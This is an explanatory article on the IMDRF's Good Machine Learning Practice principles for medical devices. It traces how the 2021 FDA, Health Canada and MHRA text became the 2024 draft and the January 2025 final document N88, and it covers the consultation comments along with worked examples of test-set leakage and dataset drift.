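# The IMDRF's Good Machine Learning Practice principles for medical devices: the 2024 draft, the consultation and the 2025 final text

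## The 2021 principles and why the IMDRF took them up

Good Machine Learning Practice (GMLP) is a set of ten short principles for developing and maintaining medical devices that use machine learning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) issued the first version on 27 October 2021 as *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) then reworked it, released a draft for comment in the summer of 2024 and published its own ten principles as document N88 in January 2025.

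### The forum and the standing of its documents

In its operating procedures, the IMDRF (2023) describes itself as a "voluntary group of medical device regulators". It dates from October 2011 and continues the work of the Global Harmonization Task Force. Its Management Committee makes decisions by consensus. In its January 2024 terms of reference, the IMDRF (2024) lists eleven committee members: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Official observers, such as the World Health Organization, attend but do not take part in decisions. Affiliate members, a category introduced in 2023, may join open meetings and open working groups. According to the IMDRF's strategic plan (2025), membership rose from 17 to 47 during the 2021–2025 planning period, largely because of affiliate members.

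The forum cannot make law. Its purpose is "convergence", which the terms of reference define as a voluntary process in which national rules grow more alike as countries adopt the same technical documents and standards. In exceptional cases, members can opt out of helping to write a technical document or of implementing it. Only the papers on the forum's own governance apply to every committee member once approved. N88 is a technical document, so it has legal force in a country only if that country writes it into its own rules. It can still have influence because affiliates undertake to use IMDRF documents, in part or in whole, as a basis for their own regulation.

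### What is different about a device built from data

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, whereas in machine learning a training algorithm derives a model from examples. Gaps or errors in those examples can become faults in the device. The IMDRF's definition of a machine learning-enabled medical device is broad, covering any device that relies on machine learning for some or all of its intended medical purpose. AgencyIQ quotes this definition from a 2022 document in *MHRA, FDA and Health Canada offer "guiding principles"*.

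An invented example is a model that flags urgent chest X-rays so that a radiologist opens those first. Its manufacturer needs a *training set*, the images from which the algorithm builds the model, and a *test set*, images held back to measure how well the finished model works. Both need a *reference standard*, the accepted right answer for each image. Here that might be the joint verdict of two radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements. If the radiologists overlook a small collapsed lung, the model's correct flag will count as an error. A CT scan would be a better standard, but most of these patients never had one.

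The company can also retrain the model on new images, and the updated version may do better on average but worse for some groups, such as very elderly patients.

Performance can also fall when the software stays the same. Suppose a hospital replaces its X-ray machines, or starts sending in bedside images from intensive care. The images no longer resemble those in the training set, so the error rate climbs, a problem known as *dataset drift*. At an IMDRF workshop in March 2023, a South Korean manufacturer with AI products on sale in several countries said that variable clinical settings change the inputs and therefore the outputs. It also complained that each country required different reports after sale. This account comes from *參加第23屆國際醫療器材法規管理論壇(IMDRF)年會系列會議* (吳, 2023), a trip report by an official of Taiwan's Food and Drug Administration.

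### How a careless split inflates a score

A test set is useful only if it represents the new patients the device will be used on, and developers can easily undermine this without noticing. In a hypothetical example, a company has 10,000 chest X-rays from 2,500 patients. Each patient's four images come mostly from a single hospital stay. The company shuffles the images and puts 8,000 in the training set and 2,000 in the test set.

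About 1,470 patients have images in both sets, although no single image is in both. A test image comes from a patient with no training images only if that patient's other three images also landed in the test set, and the chance of that is roughly 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. So around 1,984 of the 2,000 test images belong to patients who also have images in the training set.

That matters because one person's four X-rays show the same ribcage, perhaps the same pacemaker or old fracture, and usually carry the same label. A model can get the right answer by matching the patient, without detecting any disease. Say it is right on 95% of images from patients in the training set and on 80% of images from new patients. The company's test then gives:

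(1,984 × 0.95 + 16 × 0.80) ÷ 2,000 = 94.9%

If the company had split the data by patient instead of shuffling it, with 2,000 people for training and the other 500 for testing, the score would have been nearly fifteen points lower, at about 80%. The radiologists would see roughly that score in use.

Even splitting by patient is not always enough. If all 2,500 people attended one hospital, both sets reflect the same machines and the same choices about whom to X-ray, and the model may score below 80% at a second hospital.

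### The ten principles

The 2021 text runs to a couple of pages. In plain words, FDA, Health Canada and MHRA ask for the following:

1. Experts from several fields contribute throughout the product's life, so that the developer understands the clinical workflow, the benefits and the risks.
2. Developers follow good practice in software engineering, data management, cybersecurity and risk management.
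3. Study participants and datasets represent the intended patients, for example in age, sex and ethnicity, and in adequate numbers.
4. Training sets are independent of test sets.
5. The reference standard rests on the best available methods, and the developer understands its limits.
6. The model's design suits the available data and the intended use, and reduces known risks such as overfitting (a close fit to quirks of the training data that do not recur elsewhere).
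7. Where a person works with the model, the developer looks at how the two perform together, as a "human-AI team".
8. Testing shows how the device performs in clinically relevant conditions, with attention to important subgroups.
9. Users receive clear, essential information, including intended use, known limitations and performance for subgroups.
10. Developers monitor models in real use and manage the risks of retraining.

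The principles are aims more than tests, since they set no thresholds or required sample sizes. On the X-ray problem, the regulators ask that the training and test sets be "appropriately independent" and leave the developer to decide what is appropriate. They also say a developer should deal with every likely source of dependence, including patient, data acquisition and site. The shuffled split fails on patient, and the single-hospital split fails on site.

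The tenth principle mentions dataset drift only in its sentence on models that developers retrain after deployment, though a model that nobody retrains is at least as exposed to drift. The preceding sentence, a more general one on monitoring in the "real world", covers such a model.

### From three regulators to the forum

The MHRA writes in its *Horizon Scanning Case Study* that the three agencies acted because products were arriving very fast, from developers with widely different backgrounds, and the field had not settled its definitions, its data requirements or what regulators should ask for. Respondents to the FDA's early work on AI software had also called on the agency to encourage harmonisation of GMLP, as IEEE EMBS, an engineering society, noted in its summary of the FDA's first action plan on the subject.

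The three agencies presented their list as open to further work. They wrote that the principles identify areas where the IMDRF, standards organisations and other bodies "could work to advance GMLP", and they named research, educational tools, international harmonisation and consensus standards as possible joint work. They also said they expected the text to inform their wider international dealings, "including with the IMDRF". So they had envisaged a handover to the IMDRF from the start, at least as a possibility. Two of the three already sat on the forum's Management Committee through the US and Canadian delegations. The MHRA was still an official observer, according to the IMDRF's *Outcome Statement* (2021) from that September.

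In March 2023, at the forum's public meeting in Brussels, Torres (2023), in *Good Machine Learning Practice*, presented the project on behalf of the FDA. It aimed to produce a new document of internationally harmonised principles that would build on the 2021 text. The document had to fit with existing guidance on medical software and with the quality management, risk management and clinical evaluation that device regulation usually involves. In its slides for the same meeting, DITTA (2023), the trade association for medical imaging, radiotherapy and health IT companies, supported IMDRF guidance on GMLP. It also supported guidance on predetermined change control plans, under which a regulator agrees in advance to future changes to a device.

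### When the committee approved the work

One of Torres's slides gives January 2022 as the approval date for the "New Work Item Proposal", the formal request to start a project. This date seems to conflict with other records.

The committee did hold a teleconference on 27 January 2022, but the summary in the European Commission's *Meeting of the International Matters Sub-group* (2022) doesn't mention GMLP. It covers updates on current work, administrative matters and ideas for workshops. GMLP is also absent from the decisions in the IMDRF's *Outcome Statement* (2022) for April, when the committee set up a group on medical software, and its *Outcome Statement* (2022) for September, when it set up one on quality management. The IMDRF's *Outcome Statement* (2023) for the Brussels meeting is the first to include a GMLP group, led by the US and the UK. In a progress report from the same month,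 the IMDRF (2023) called the AI group "recently approved" and reported no progress. 吳, who was in Brussels, wrote that the committee had agreed to the group in January 2023.

The UK's position also supports this. The UK joined the committee only in April 2022, and the 2023 procedures require a working group's chair to come from a committee member or be an expert designated by one. A British co-chair would have been an awkward choice in January 2022, though earlier procedures may have differed.

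January 2023 is therefore much more likely, and the slide probably has the wrong year. That date also fits the forum's target of 18 to 24 months for a work item, since N88 came out two years later. We can't check it against the committee's decisions, because the terms of reference require an outcome statement only for the face-to-face meetings in March and September, and the January meetings are teleconferences. The proposal would settle the date, but in December 2025 the IMDRF still listed publishing approved proposals among its plans for the next five years.

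### The working group

Torres expected work to begin within a couple of weeks, but the Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled Working Group first met nearly six months later, on 13 September 2023, with monthly meetings planned after that. Its co-chairs were Matthew Diamond of the FDA and Russell Pearson of the MHRA, who had worked on the 2021 principles and called them "just the first step".

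Diamond and Pearson set out their aims in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Enabled (AI/ML) Working Group*, for the forum's Berlin session that month. They made "rapid consensus building" a priority, both to lower product and development risks and "to protect against regulatory divergence", where regulators each write their own rules. The X-ray company might then need one kind of test set for the US regulator and another for Japan's. Diamond and Pearson pointed to the speed of the technology and to an influx of manufacturers from pharmaceuticals, software engineering and data science, who may never have dealt with a device regulator. They also named speed as the group's main challenge, which may be why it started from the ten existing principles instead of writing new ones.

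Their list of participants has eighteen entries:

- **Countries and the EU:** Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, the European Union, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, the UK and the US.
- **Regional bodies:** the African Medical Devices Forum, the Pan American Health Organization and the Global Harmonization Working Party (GHWP).
- **Industry associations:** DITTA and the Global Medical Technology Alliance (GMTA).

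Companies that the principles would affect thus had seats in the group that wrote them. The rules allowed industry to send up to two representatives to an open working group. A later version of the group's web page, the IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled*, lists staff of GE Healthcare, Siemens Healthineers, Shimadzu, Medtronic and Johnson & Johnson among the participants. The terms of reference also mention academics, medical professionals, and patient and consumer groups as usual participants in technical work, but no organisation representing any of them is on the 2023 list.

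China is also missing from the list, so its regulator had no seat of its own when the work began. This is not evidence that China rejected the principles. China was a founding member of the forum and led its group on clinical evaluation in 2021. It was on the Management Committee in January 2024 and was still a member in September 2026, according to Pugh and Loh (2026), in *IMDRF Publishes Report on Implementation of IMDRF Guidance*. Committee members need to join only two thirds of the working groups, and Russia, also a committee member, is not on the list either. China may even have taken part indirectly, because it had taken the chair of the GHWP in February 2023, though the list does not show whom the GHWP sent.

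## The 2024 draft: how the ten principles were rewritten

By March 2024 the working group had assigned two tasks to subgroups, according to *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Working Group*, Shedd's slides for that month's IMDRF session. One subgroup dealt with generative AI (models that produce new text or images) and large language models, the kind behind chatbots. The other had to align the text with existing IMDRF documents and add references to them. These tasks account for the draft's footnotes and its new paragraph on generative AI. Several of the most important changes fall outside both tasks, and the draft does not explain them.

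The 2024 draft, dated 13 June, keeps the ten principles in their 2021 order. Five headings are the same apart from spelling, but the text under all ten is different. The draft doesn't mention the 2021 principles, so readers can find the changes only by comparing the two texts.

### Wording for many legal systems

The working group changed FDA, Health Canada and MHRA's "intended use" to "intended use/ intended purpose", which appears seven times in the draft. The IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2013) already treated the pair as a single term, taking the definition from a 2011 document by the forum's predecessor. The term means the manufacturer's "objective intent" for the product, as shown in its specifications, instructions and other information. Sales and marketing material can count too. If the X-ray company says in its manual that the model only sorts the queue, but promises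 in its brochure that it will find cancers, a regulator may take the brochure into account.

None of these documents explains why both terms appear. The most likely reason is that national laws differ, and including both lets each regulator find its own term. UK regulations define "intended purpose", as the MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* shows, while US rules use "intended use".

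The working group also replaced the term "ML-enabled" with "AI-enabled", which widened the term more than the content of the principles. Some medical software runs on hand-written rules, and many would call it AI, but it has no training set to keep separate from a test set. The footnote to the new term refers to a 2022 IMDRF glossary of *machine learning*-enabled devices. The IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a later draft, also uses "AI-enabled".

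The footnotes cite ten IMDRF documents. Three are on cybersecurity, and the others cover subjects such as risk categories, quality management, clinical evaluation and health equity. Two of the ten were still drafts. The working group numbered its own draft N73, a number one of the cybersecurity papers already had. That may be why the final text became N88. Only Principle 7, on the human-AI team, has no footnote.

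Some of these references supply detail that the principles lack. Principle 1 now opens with the demand that the intended use be "well understood", and its first footnote cites the IMDRF's *Medical Device Software* (2024), one of the two drafts. That document lists seven elements of a good statement of intended use:

- the medical purpose
- the condition and its stage
- the patients
- the users
- the setting
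- any contraindications
- what the software does, including how its inputs and outputs fit into the clinical workflow

It also treats two otherwise identical products as different devices if their contexts of use differ. The X-ray model would be one device in a hospital where radiologists read every image and another in a rural clinic with no radiologist.

The 2021 list mentioned only one of the existing requirements that Torres had wanted the new principles to build on, risk management. The working group added quality management to Principle 2 and clinical evaluation to Principle 3. A quality management system is a company's set of procedures for controlling design, suppliers, complaints and corrections. Established device makers usually have one already, so the addition matters most to the newcomers from software and data science whom Diamond and Pearson had described. The working group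 also added usability to Principle 2 and expanded its list of data properties to protect from authenticity and integrity to include traceability, confidentiality and availability.

### New demands on developers

Six principles changed in ways that could alter what a developer does.

| Principle | 2021 | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Representative data | Examples are age, gender, sex, race and ethnicity | Adds geographical location and disease |
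| 4. Independent test sets | Nothing on external validation | Its extent "should be proportionate to risk" |
| 5. Reference standard | "Best available methods" | "Fit-for-purpose", with a documented rationale |
| 7. Human-AI team | Applies where there is a "human in the loop" | No such condition |
| 9. Information for users | Nothing on benefits and risks or study methodology | Includes both |
| 10. Monitoring | Models can "be monitored" in real use | "An appropriate level of ongoing monitoring", with a "risk-based focus" |

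Principle 3 now includes geography, which is relevant to the company that took all its images from one hospital. Disease matters because a model that learned to recognize pneumonia from severe hospital cases may miss mild ones in a clinic. The working group also added dataset drift to this principle, a term that previously appeared only in the sentence about retraining. Developers should now look for subgroups in which the model may underperform "including over time".

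External validation means testing a model on data from places or patients not used to develop it. The 2021 text named site as a possible source of dependence between training and test data but did not ask for testing at another site. The draft assumes that developers will do external validation and ties its extent to risk. If the X-ray model only reorders a queue and radiologists still read every image, a test at one more hospital might be enough. A model that cleared patients to go home without a radiologist reading their images would need far more testing. The working group did not specify how much testing each level of risk requires, or whether a low-risk device could skip external validation.

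The draft of Principle 5 loosens the standard of quality but adds paperwork. Under the 2021 wording, a regulator could ask why the X-ray company had relied on radiologists' opinions instead of CT scans, although the word "available" already gave the company some leeway. Under the draft, the company can use the radiologists' opinions if it documents why and checks that they suit the setting where the device will be used. It should also base the choice on "broad consensus where available" and on suitable expertise. How strict the principle is depends on how critically a regulator reads the company's rationale. The draft also uses only the term "reference standard", which the 2021 text used interchangeably with "reference dataset".

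The working group dropped from Principle 7 the condition that there be a "human in the loop", a person who checks or acts on a model's output before it takes effect. This extended human factors (the study of how people actually use a device) to products that act on their own. For example, someone wearing an insulin pump that sets doses automatically can still misread an alarm or fit the pump badly. The draft lists user skills, expertise, understanding and error, and covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as normal use. Radiologists putting off every unflagged X-ray until the next morning would be an example of misuse that the company ought to expect. The group also cut the 2021 phrase about the "human interpretability" of outputs, which the new wording on users' understanding partly replaces, and the warning against looking only at the model "in isolation".

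Principle 9 gives buyers more information for judging a device. A hospital cannot tell from an accuracy of 94.9% whether the company split its images by patient, but a description of the study methodology would show this. Users should also learn the "scope and timing" of updates, but they lose the 2021 promise of "ready access" to information.

The new wording of Principle 10 sounds firmer than it is. Both versions require only that deployed models "have the capability" to be monitored, so, read literally, either could be satisfied by a device that nobody monitors. The draft does add that monitoring should be ongoing, but the phrase "risk-based" allows makers of low-risk devices to do less, as it does for external validation.

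The working group made smaller edits elsewhere. Under Principle 6, developers previously had to consider "global and local performance", which might have referred to places, patient groups or both. The draft refers instead to the overall patient population and its subgroups, which is clearer but removes any suggestion that "local" meant the individual hospital. In the draft of Principle 8, test plans must be methodologically as well as statistically sound.

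### Generative AI and software of unknown provenance

The three regulators issued their principles 13 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and did not mention generative AI. The working group added a paragraph on it to the introduction but left the term out of the ten principles.

The paragraph begins with the importance of describing a product's intended use and identifying its regulatory status. A language model can answer medical questions whether or not its maker meant it to, so its abilities are a poor guide to whether it is a medical device. Even a product with a clear medical purpose can be used outside it. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes a hypothetical tool that helps general practitioners decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. A doctor then asks it to rule out a lung abscess,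 and when it answers, it is being used for a condition that its maker never assessed. The example shows why a fixed statement of intended use is harder to maintain when users can type anything.

Performance is also harder to measure. The X-ray model either flags an image or doesn't, so the company can count its errors against the reference standard. A model that writes the whole radiology report could write many acceptable versions and make many kinds of error. In its summary of the FDA's views, Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, gives the example of software that summarises a consultation and might insert a diagnosis nobody discussed. The working group wrote that the science of measuring such errors "is maturing", but did not name a method.

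In its most specific argument, the working group warned that fine-tuning a foundation model may bring in "significant quantities" of software of unknown provenance (SOUP), because the device maker may have only limited documentation for the foundation model. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, often from another company, on which developers build products. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a smaller, specialised dataset.

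The draft does not define SOUP. The term comes from IEC 62304, the international standard on the life cycle of medical device software. ISPE's *IMDRF (Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled) WG Comment Form* (2024), a response to the draft from a pharmaceutical engineering society, quotes the definition. Software counts as SOUP in either of two cases:

- It is already developed and generally available, and nobody developed it for use in a medical device.
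- Someone developed it earlier, and adequate records of that development are not available.

The working group relied on the second case, in which a device maker fine-tunes a model whose developer has disclosed little about how it was built. Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour but does not supply the missing records, so the finished device contains software with an unknown history. The premise is sound, since according to Helsedirektoratet's summary, the FDA found that device makers often have limited information about the architecture, training methods and data of other companies' foundation models.

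But the argument is narrower than it needed to be. Most foundation models that a device maker can buy or download would count as SOUP under the first case, however good their records are. A company that leaves the model unchanged and steers it with written instructions has the same gap in its files, so fine-tuning isn't the cause of the problem.

*Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed treating other companies' machine learning models as SOUP seven months before the 2021 principles came out. The paper also sets out what IEC 62304 then requires of the manufacturer, which must specify what the component has to do and what hardware it needs, plan its integration and testing, and manage its risks. The manufacturer must also keep a register of such components, follow the faults that their maintainers publish,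 and reassess the risks when a component changes.

Those duties fit an ordinary software library better than a foundation model. A library has a defined function and usually a public list of bugs, while a general-purpose model may have neither. Stirbu and colleagues therefore wanted the model's developer to supply more, including descriptions of the input data, the algorithm's design and its output decisions. The working group expected much the same information to be missing. Without it, the X-ray company would also struggle with Principle 4, because it could not show that its test images were absent from the base model's training data.

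St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues, in *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development*, likewise argue that ordinary SOUP requirements do not cover these risks. They polled 44 people at a conference on medical device cybersecurity in Boston in October 2025. Asked what a pre-trained model was, 34% chose "SOUP item" and 43% chose "AI component". The researchers took this as a sign of confusion in the industry, but the evidence is weak because the sample was small and a model can be both. The working group dropped the term, and the introduction to the final text has a different sentence about foundation models.

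### Was the draft "identical" to the 2021 text?

The 2024 draft kept the ten themes of the 2021 principles in the same order, but changed the wording and what developers should do. *IMDRF publishes AI/ML guiding principles echoing US, UK, Canadian regulators* (Al-Faruque, 2024), which appeared in the trade outlet *Regulatory Focus* on 1 July 2024, the same day as the draft, called the two sets of principles "identical". But the article itself quotes the draft's sentence on documenting the choice of reference standard, which has no counterpart in the 2021 text.

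Consultants judged the final text, which kept most of the draft's changes, in the same way but more mildly. Sobande (2025), in *IMDRF Releases Key Guidance Documents for Medical Device Software*, called it aligned with the 2021 principles "except for minor refinements in wording". That description fits Principle 8 well enough, but not Principle 4, where external validation is new, or Principle 7, which now covers devices that the old wording left out. A manufacturer that had followed the 2021 list and relied on either summary could have missed both changes.

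As Al-Faruque noted, the draft does not mention the separate transparency principles that the three regulators published on 13 June 2024, the date on the draft. Al-Faruque's article calls these an update of the 2021 list, but the MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) presents them as further principles that build on it, especially on Principles 7 and 9. The working group must have known about them, since the FDA and the MHRA chaired it. Timing may explain the omission, as may the group's choice to cite only IMDRF documents.

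The transparency principles define transparency as how clearly a manufacturer communicates appropriate information to the relevant audiences. These include the device's users, patients, hospital administrators and the bodies that pay for care. The regulators also recommend human-centred design, in which the developer involves these people throughout and tests whether they understand the information. For example, warnings might appear on screen at a risky step instead of only in a manual.

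Some of this overlaps with the draft's Principle 9, which covers benefits and risks, fit with the clinical workflow and, as far as possible, the basis for an output. The three regulators go further by suggesting confidence intervals for outputs, the naming of patient groups that the data represent poorly, and an explanation of how a hospital can test the device on site before relying on it. Such a test would show that the X-ray model's score was inflated.

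## The consultation of summer 2024 and the comments received

The IMDRF released the draft on 1 July 2024, according to Al-Faruque, and took public comments for sixty days, until the closing date of 30 August listed in its *Closed consultations*. On its consultation page, the IMDRF told respondents to fill in a template and e-mail it to an FDA mailbox. The template has a row for each comment, with columns for the passage, the comment, a proposed change and a "Resolution", presumably the working group's answer.

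### What the rules require

Under the IMDRF's *Standard Operating Procedures* (2023), the chair of an open working group should invite members to share a working draft with outside experts and stakeholders before the public consultation. These early versions are not posted on the website. DITTA and GMTA, the two industry associations in the group, could therefore comment months before July.

Once the Management Committee approves a draft for consultation, the forum posts it online, generally for no more than three months. The rules recommend that committee members also collect comments in their own countries. The working group can submit a final version only when it has reached consensus and "all comments have been appropriately resolved".

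The rules do not define "appropriately", and their sections on consultation do not require the group to publish the comments, count them or explain why it rejected any. The IMDRF's *Standard Operating Procedures* (2025) uses the same wording, so it very probably applied throughout the work on N88.

### How much of the record is public

Very little has been published about the comments received. In the IMDRF's *AI/ML Enabled Medical Devices Working Group Updates* (2024), slides from September 2024, the group reported that it was reviewing comments and aimed to submit a final version by the end of the year. It did not say how many comments it had received. The IMDRF's *Outcome Statement 26th Session of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum* (2024), from the same month, does not mention the comments. Neither do the group's slides for March 2025, the IMDRF's *WG Activities Update*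 (2025), or its slides for September 2025, Diamond and Pearson's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Enabled Devices* (2025). The IMDRF does not appear to have published a table of responses.

There also appears to be no public submission from DITTA, GMTA, the device makers' associations AdvaMed and MedTech Europe, or any medical college or patient group. Some of them may well have commented privately. The Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance, which represents makers of imaging equipment, sent the FDA comments on the GMLP principles, but The ICE Community describes these as comments on the 2021 text.

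The IMDRF's software group later disclosed a little more about its own consultation on a draft about predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which ran from October to December 2025. The IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Working Group Update* (2026) reported 143 comments from 10 stakeholders and summarised their themes, such as whether to broaden the plans' scope, but did not name the stakeholders. By the time of this consultation, respondents used an online form, on which the IMDRF (2025) promised to resolve feedback "where possible".

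Only one submission on the GMLP draft is available in full, from ISPE, the pharmaceutical engineering society. ISPE dated its form 30 August, the last day of the consultation, and made 26 comments over 13 pages. If the GMLP draft drew as many comments as the PCCP draft, ISPE's would be less than a fifth of the total.

ISPE's comments reflect its background as an engineering society and do not represent the views of all commenters. For example, it wanted the introduction to mention validation for uses covered by "GxP", the good-practice rules that govern how companies make and test medicines. A patient group would probably have had other priorities and might have opposed some of ISPE's requests.

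### Terms that ISPE wanted the IMDRF to define

ISPE complained that the draft introduced the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) without adequately defining it, and proposed the definition in IEC 62304. That definition would have made the text clearer, especially for companies new to medical devices.

A separate ISPE request would have undone some of that by adding to the introduction that declaring a foundation model to be SOUP "should be based on a risk-based approach". Under the IEC definition, software is SOUP because of what its developers made it for or because their records are inadequate, and a low-risk use changes neither fact. Risk can reasonably determine how much a manufacturer must do about such a component, but not whether it is SOUP. The working group dropped the term, so the final text has neither addition.

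ISPE also asked for a definition of "human-AI team", which it could not find in the draft or in the IMDRF's glossary of machine learning terms. It could not tell whether the phrase meant the same as "human in the loop". The answer affects which devices Principle 7 covers. If the terms are synonyms, the principle applies only where a person checks or acts on the output, and removing that condition from the 2021 wording changed nothing. If "team" includes a patient who wears an automatic insulin pump, the principle is much broader. This was one of ISPE's best requests, and a single sentence could have met it, but the final text still has no definition.

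Under Principle 5, ISPE asked who has to accept a reference standard for it to count as "accepted". It wanted to include acceptance by expert communities, standards bodies and other third parties, whereas a manufacturer might think that only a regulator's acceptance counts. ISPE also wanted manufacturers to base their choice of standard on the device's intended use. The X-ray company would then have to explain why the judgment of two radiologists is good enough for sorting a queue, even if it would not be for ruling out disease.

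The question about "accepted" was a good one, but ISPE did not answer it. It proposed deleting the word in one place and replacing it in another with "appropriate", which is no more precise and leaves the judgement to the manufacturer, at least until a regulator objects. Listing the bodies whose acceptance counts would have been clearer without weakening the principle. The working group kept "accepted" and did not explain it.

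### Requests that would loosen the principles

ISPE's most consequential request was that manufacturers be allowed to give a "scientifically and risk-based justification" for using a less representative dataset. It argued that some patient characteristics are irrelevant to a device and that data on rare diseases are difficult to collect.

Rare diseases do make it hard to measure how well a model works for each group of patients. Suppose a country has 300 known patients with a rare lung disease, and a company keeps 60 of them for its test set. If a quarter of the 60 are over 75, the company can test its model on only 15 patients in that age group. If the model detects the disease in 12 of them, or 80%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%, so the model might miss almost half of such patients or hardly any. The company cannot narrow that range much by collecting more data,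 because the country has few other patients to recruit.

The argument about irrelevant characteristics is weaker, because the draft already called for only "relevant" characteristics to be "sufficiently represented". A company could leave out the others.

ISPE's proposed wording also went further than its reasons supported. It would have required data collection protocols to "consider" representation instead of "ensure" it, and did not require a justification. A company that could easily have recruited elderly patients could consider doing so, decide against it and still comply. An exception for rare diseases, with a written justification, would have matched ISPE's argument much better, but the final text has no such exception.

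ISPE similarly proposed deleting "external" from Principle 4's sentence on external validation, saying that the term is "not universally understood" and that all validation should be proportionate to risk. The draft did not define the term, but deleting "external" would have let the X-ray company satisfy the sentence by running more tests at the hospital that supplied its training images, where the score is least informative. The working group kept the word and still did not define it.

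ISPE objected to the statement in Principle 1 that a device should address "clinically meaningful needs", because doctors and patients may disagree about what is meaningful. It preferred that the device address its intended use. That is easier to check, but the manufacturer writes the intended use, so a model that accurately measured something no doctor acts on would pass. ISPE also wanted to remove the phrase "well understood" from the same principle, since the draft did not specify who must understand the intended use. Both phrases are still in the final text.

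Principle 7 of the draft says that "human factors considerations are addressed". ISPE feared that regulators would read this as requiring human factors validation testing for every device. In such a test, people similar to the intended users carry out realistic tasks with the device while observers record mistakes. ISPE argued that a manufacturer should first analyse the risks of use and then decide whether the test is needed.

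That order of work is sensible. A model that only reorders a list probably needs less testing with users than one that tells patients how much of a drug to take. The draft did not mention validation testing, so ISPE was guarding against a possible misreading. But its version told manufacturers to "consider" appropriate human factors processes, which is weaker than telling them to address the issues. A sentence saying that the amount of testing depends on risk would have been enough. The working group kept the original phrase and did not add such a sentence.

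### Gaps that ISPE found in the draft

Some of ISPE's comments would have made the principles more demanding. The most important concerned manufacturers that use another company's foundation model and control it only with prompts (written instructions). These manufacturers, like those that fine-tune such a model, cannot easily check whether their test data overlap with the supplier's training data.

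Suppose the X-ray company prompts a foundation model to draft radiology reports and tests it on a well-known public collection of X-rays. If the supplier trained the model on the same collection, the model may reproduce reports from its training data, and the score will be too high. This is the same problem as with the shuffled images, but the company cannot fix it by splitting its data differently.

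ISPE suggested a comment on "reasonable efforts" to keep the two datasets independent, but did not propose any wording. Reasonable efforts might include asking the supplier for information, or testing on unpublished hospital images taken after the supplier had finished training. This is a lower standard than the draft's requirement that developers address "all potential sources of dependence", but one a manufacturer could meet. Principle 4 of the final text does not cover this situation, although the introduction discusses foundation models from other companies.

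ISPE also suggested that a model should ideally signal when an input falls outside the range of its training data. If a hospital sent a child's X-ray to a model trained only on adults, for example, the radiologist would see a warning. Without one, the model might return a confident answer that nobody has reason to question. A reliable warning is difficult to build because the developer has to decide how unusual an image must be to trigger it, but few of ISPE's ideas would have protected patients more directly. The working group did not adopt the suggestion and asks only that manufacturers tell users which inputs are acceptable.

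For Principle 8, ISPE proposed a sentence on whether infrastructure and hardware are fit for purpose, particularly the computing power needed to train the model and explain its outputs. This would have extended the principle from the model to the equipment that supports it. The hospital's equipment can matter as much as the developer's. For example, an accurate model is of no use if a slow server delays its flag until after the radiologist has read the image.

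The working group also left out several smaller requests:

| Principle | ISPE's request | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Define the purpose of the AI within the device, and the system's boundaries | More demanding: risk analysis would have to cover links to other equipment |
| 2 | Add user requirements to the fundamentals of model design | Slightly more demanding |
| 5 | Cover reference methods, for models that imitate a laboratory test | Clearer: the test method would be the reference, not samples from particular patients |
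| 6 | Explain "available data", since companies have unequal access to data | Clearer |
| 6 | Delete "clinical" from "clinical benefits and risks" | Broader, but with less focus on patients |
| 9 | Specify which "characteristics" of the training and test data users should learn | Clearer: might include data sources, quality and patient demographics |
| 10 | Describe the monitoring system, including where it runs and whether it uses AI itself | More demanding |

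ISPE seems to have misunderstood part of Principle 2, which refers to design processes that record and communicate "decisions and rationale". In one comment, ISPE asked to add "explainability" there, meaning how well people can understand a model's outputs. But the passage is about design processes, so the decisions are most likely the developers', not the model's.

### Unfinished documents and further guidance

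In four of the 26 entries, ISPE objected that the draft cited two unapproved papers, one on health equity and one on describing medical device software and its risks. ISPE wanted the IMDRF to cite only approved papers. A company that bases its procedures on a draft may have to redo them when the text changes.

The final text still cites both as drafts. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025) reported in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* that the IMDRF finalised the software paper on the same day as N88, so that citation was already out of date. They found "numerous revisions" to the draft, and the IMDRF had also changed the title. A manufacturer who follows the footnote to Principle 1 will therefore look for a superseded version.

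ISPE also asked for more guidance on how GMLP fits with quality and risk management, and on how to monitor and retrain models. It suggested building on the five principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) that the US, Canadian and UK regulators had already published. Three weeks later, according to the IMDRF's outcome statement, the Management Committee approved two new related projects, one on managing AI over its life cycle and one on PCCPs. ISPE probably had little influence on this decision. The life cycle proposal was a revised version, so the working group had most likely begun it before ISPE's form arrived.

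ISPE's last broader request was for the introduction to explain how regulators would use the principles when deciding on devices. A manufacturer would want to know, for example, whether a regulator could refuse approval because a device had been tested at only one hospital. The IMDRF could not have promised an answer, because its operating procedures leave implementation to each national regulator. It could have said so in N88, but the working group wrote in the introduction only that further joint work on GMLP, such as research and consensus standards, is meant to inform regulators' policies and guidelines.

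## The final text of January 2025 and its use since

The working group finished the principles about five months after the consultation closed. The final text is dated 27 January 2025, and Al-Faruque and Mezher reported its release two days later. It was numbered N88, whereas the draft had shared the number N73 with a cybersecurity paper.

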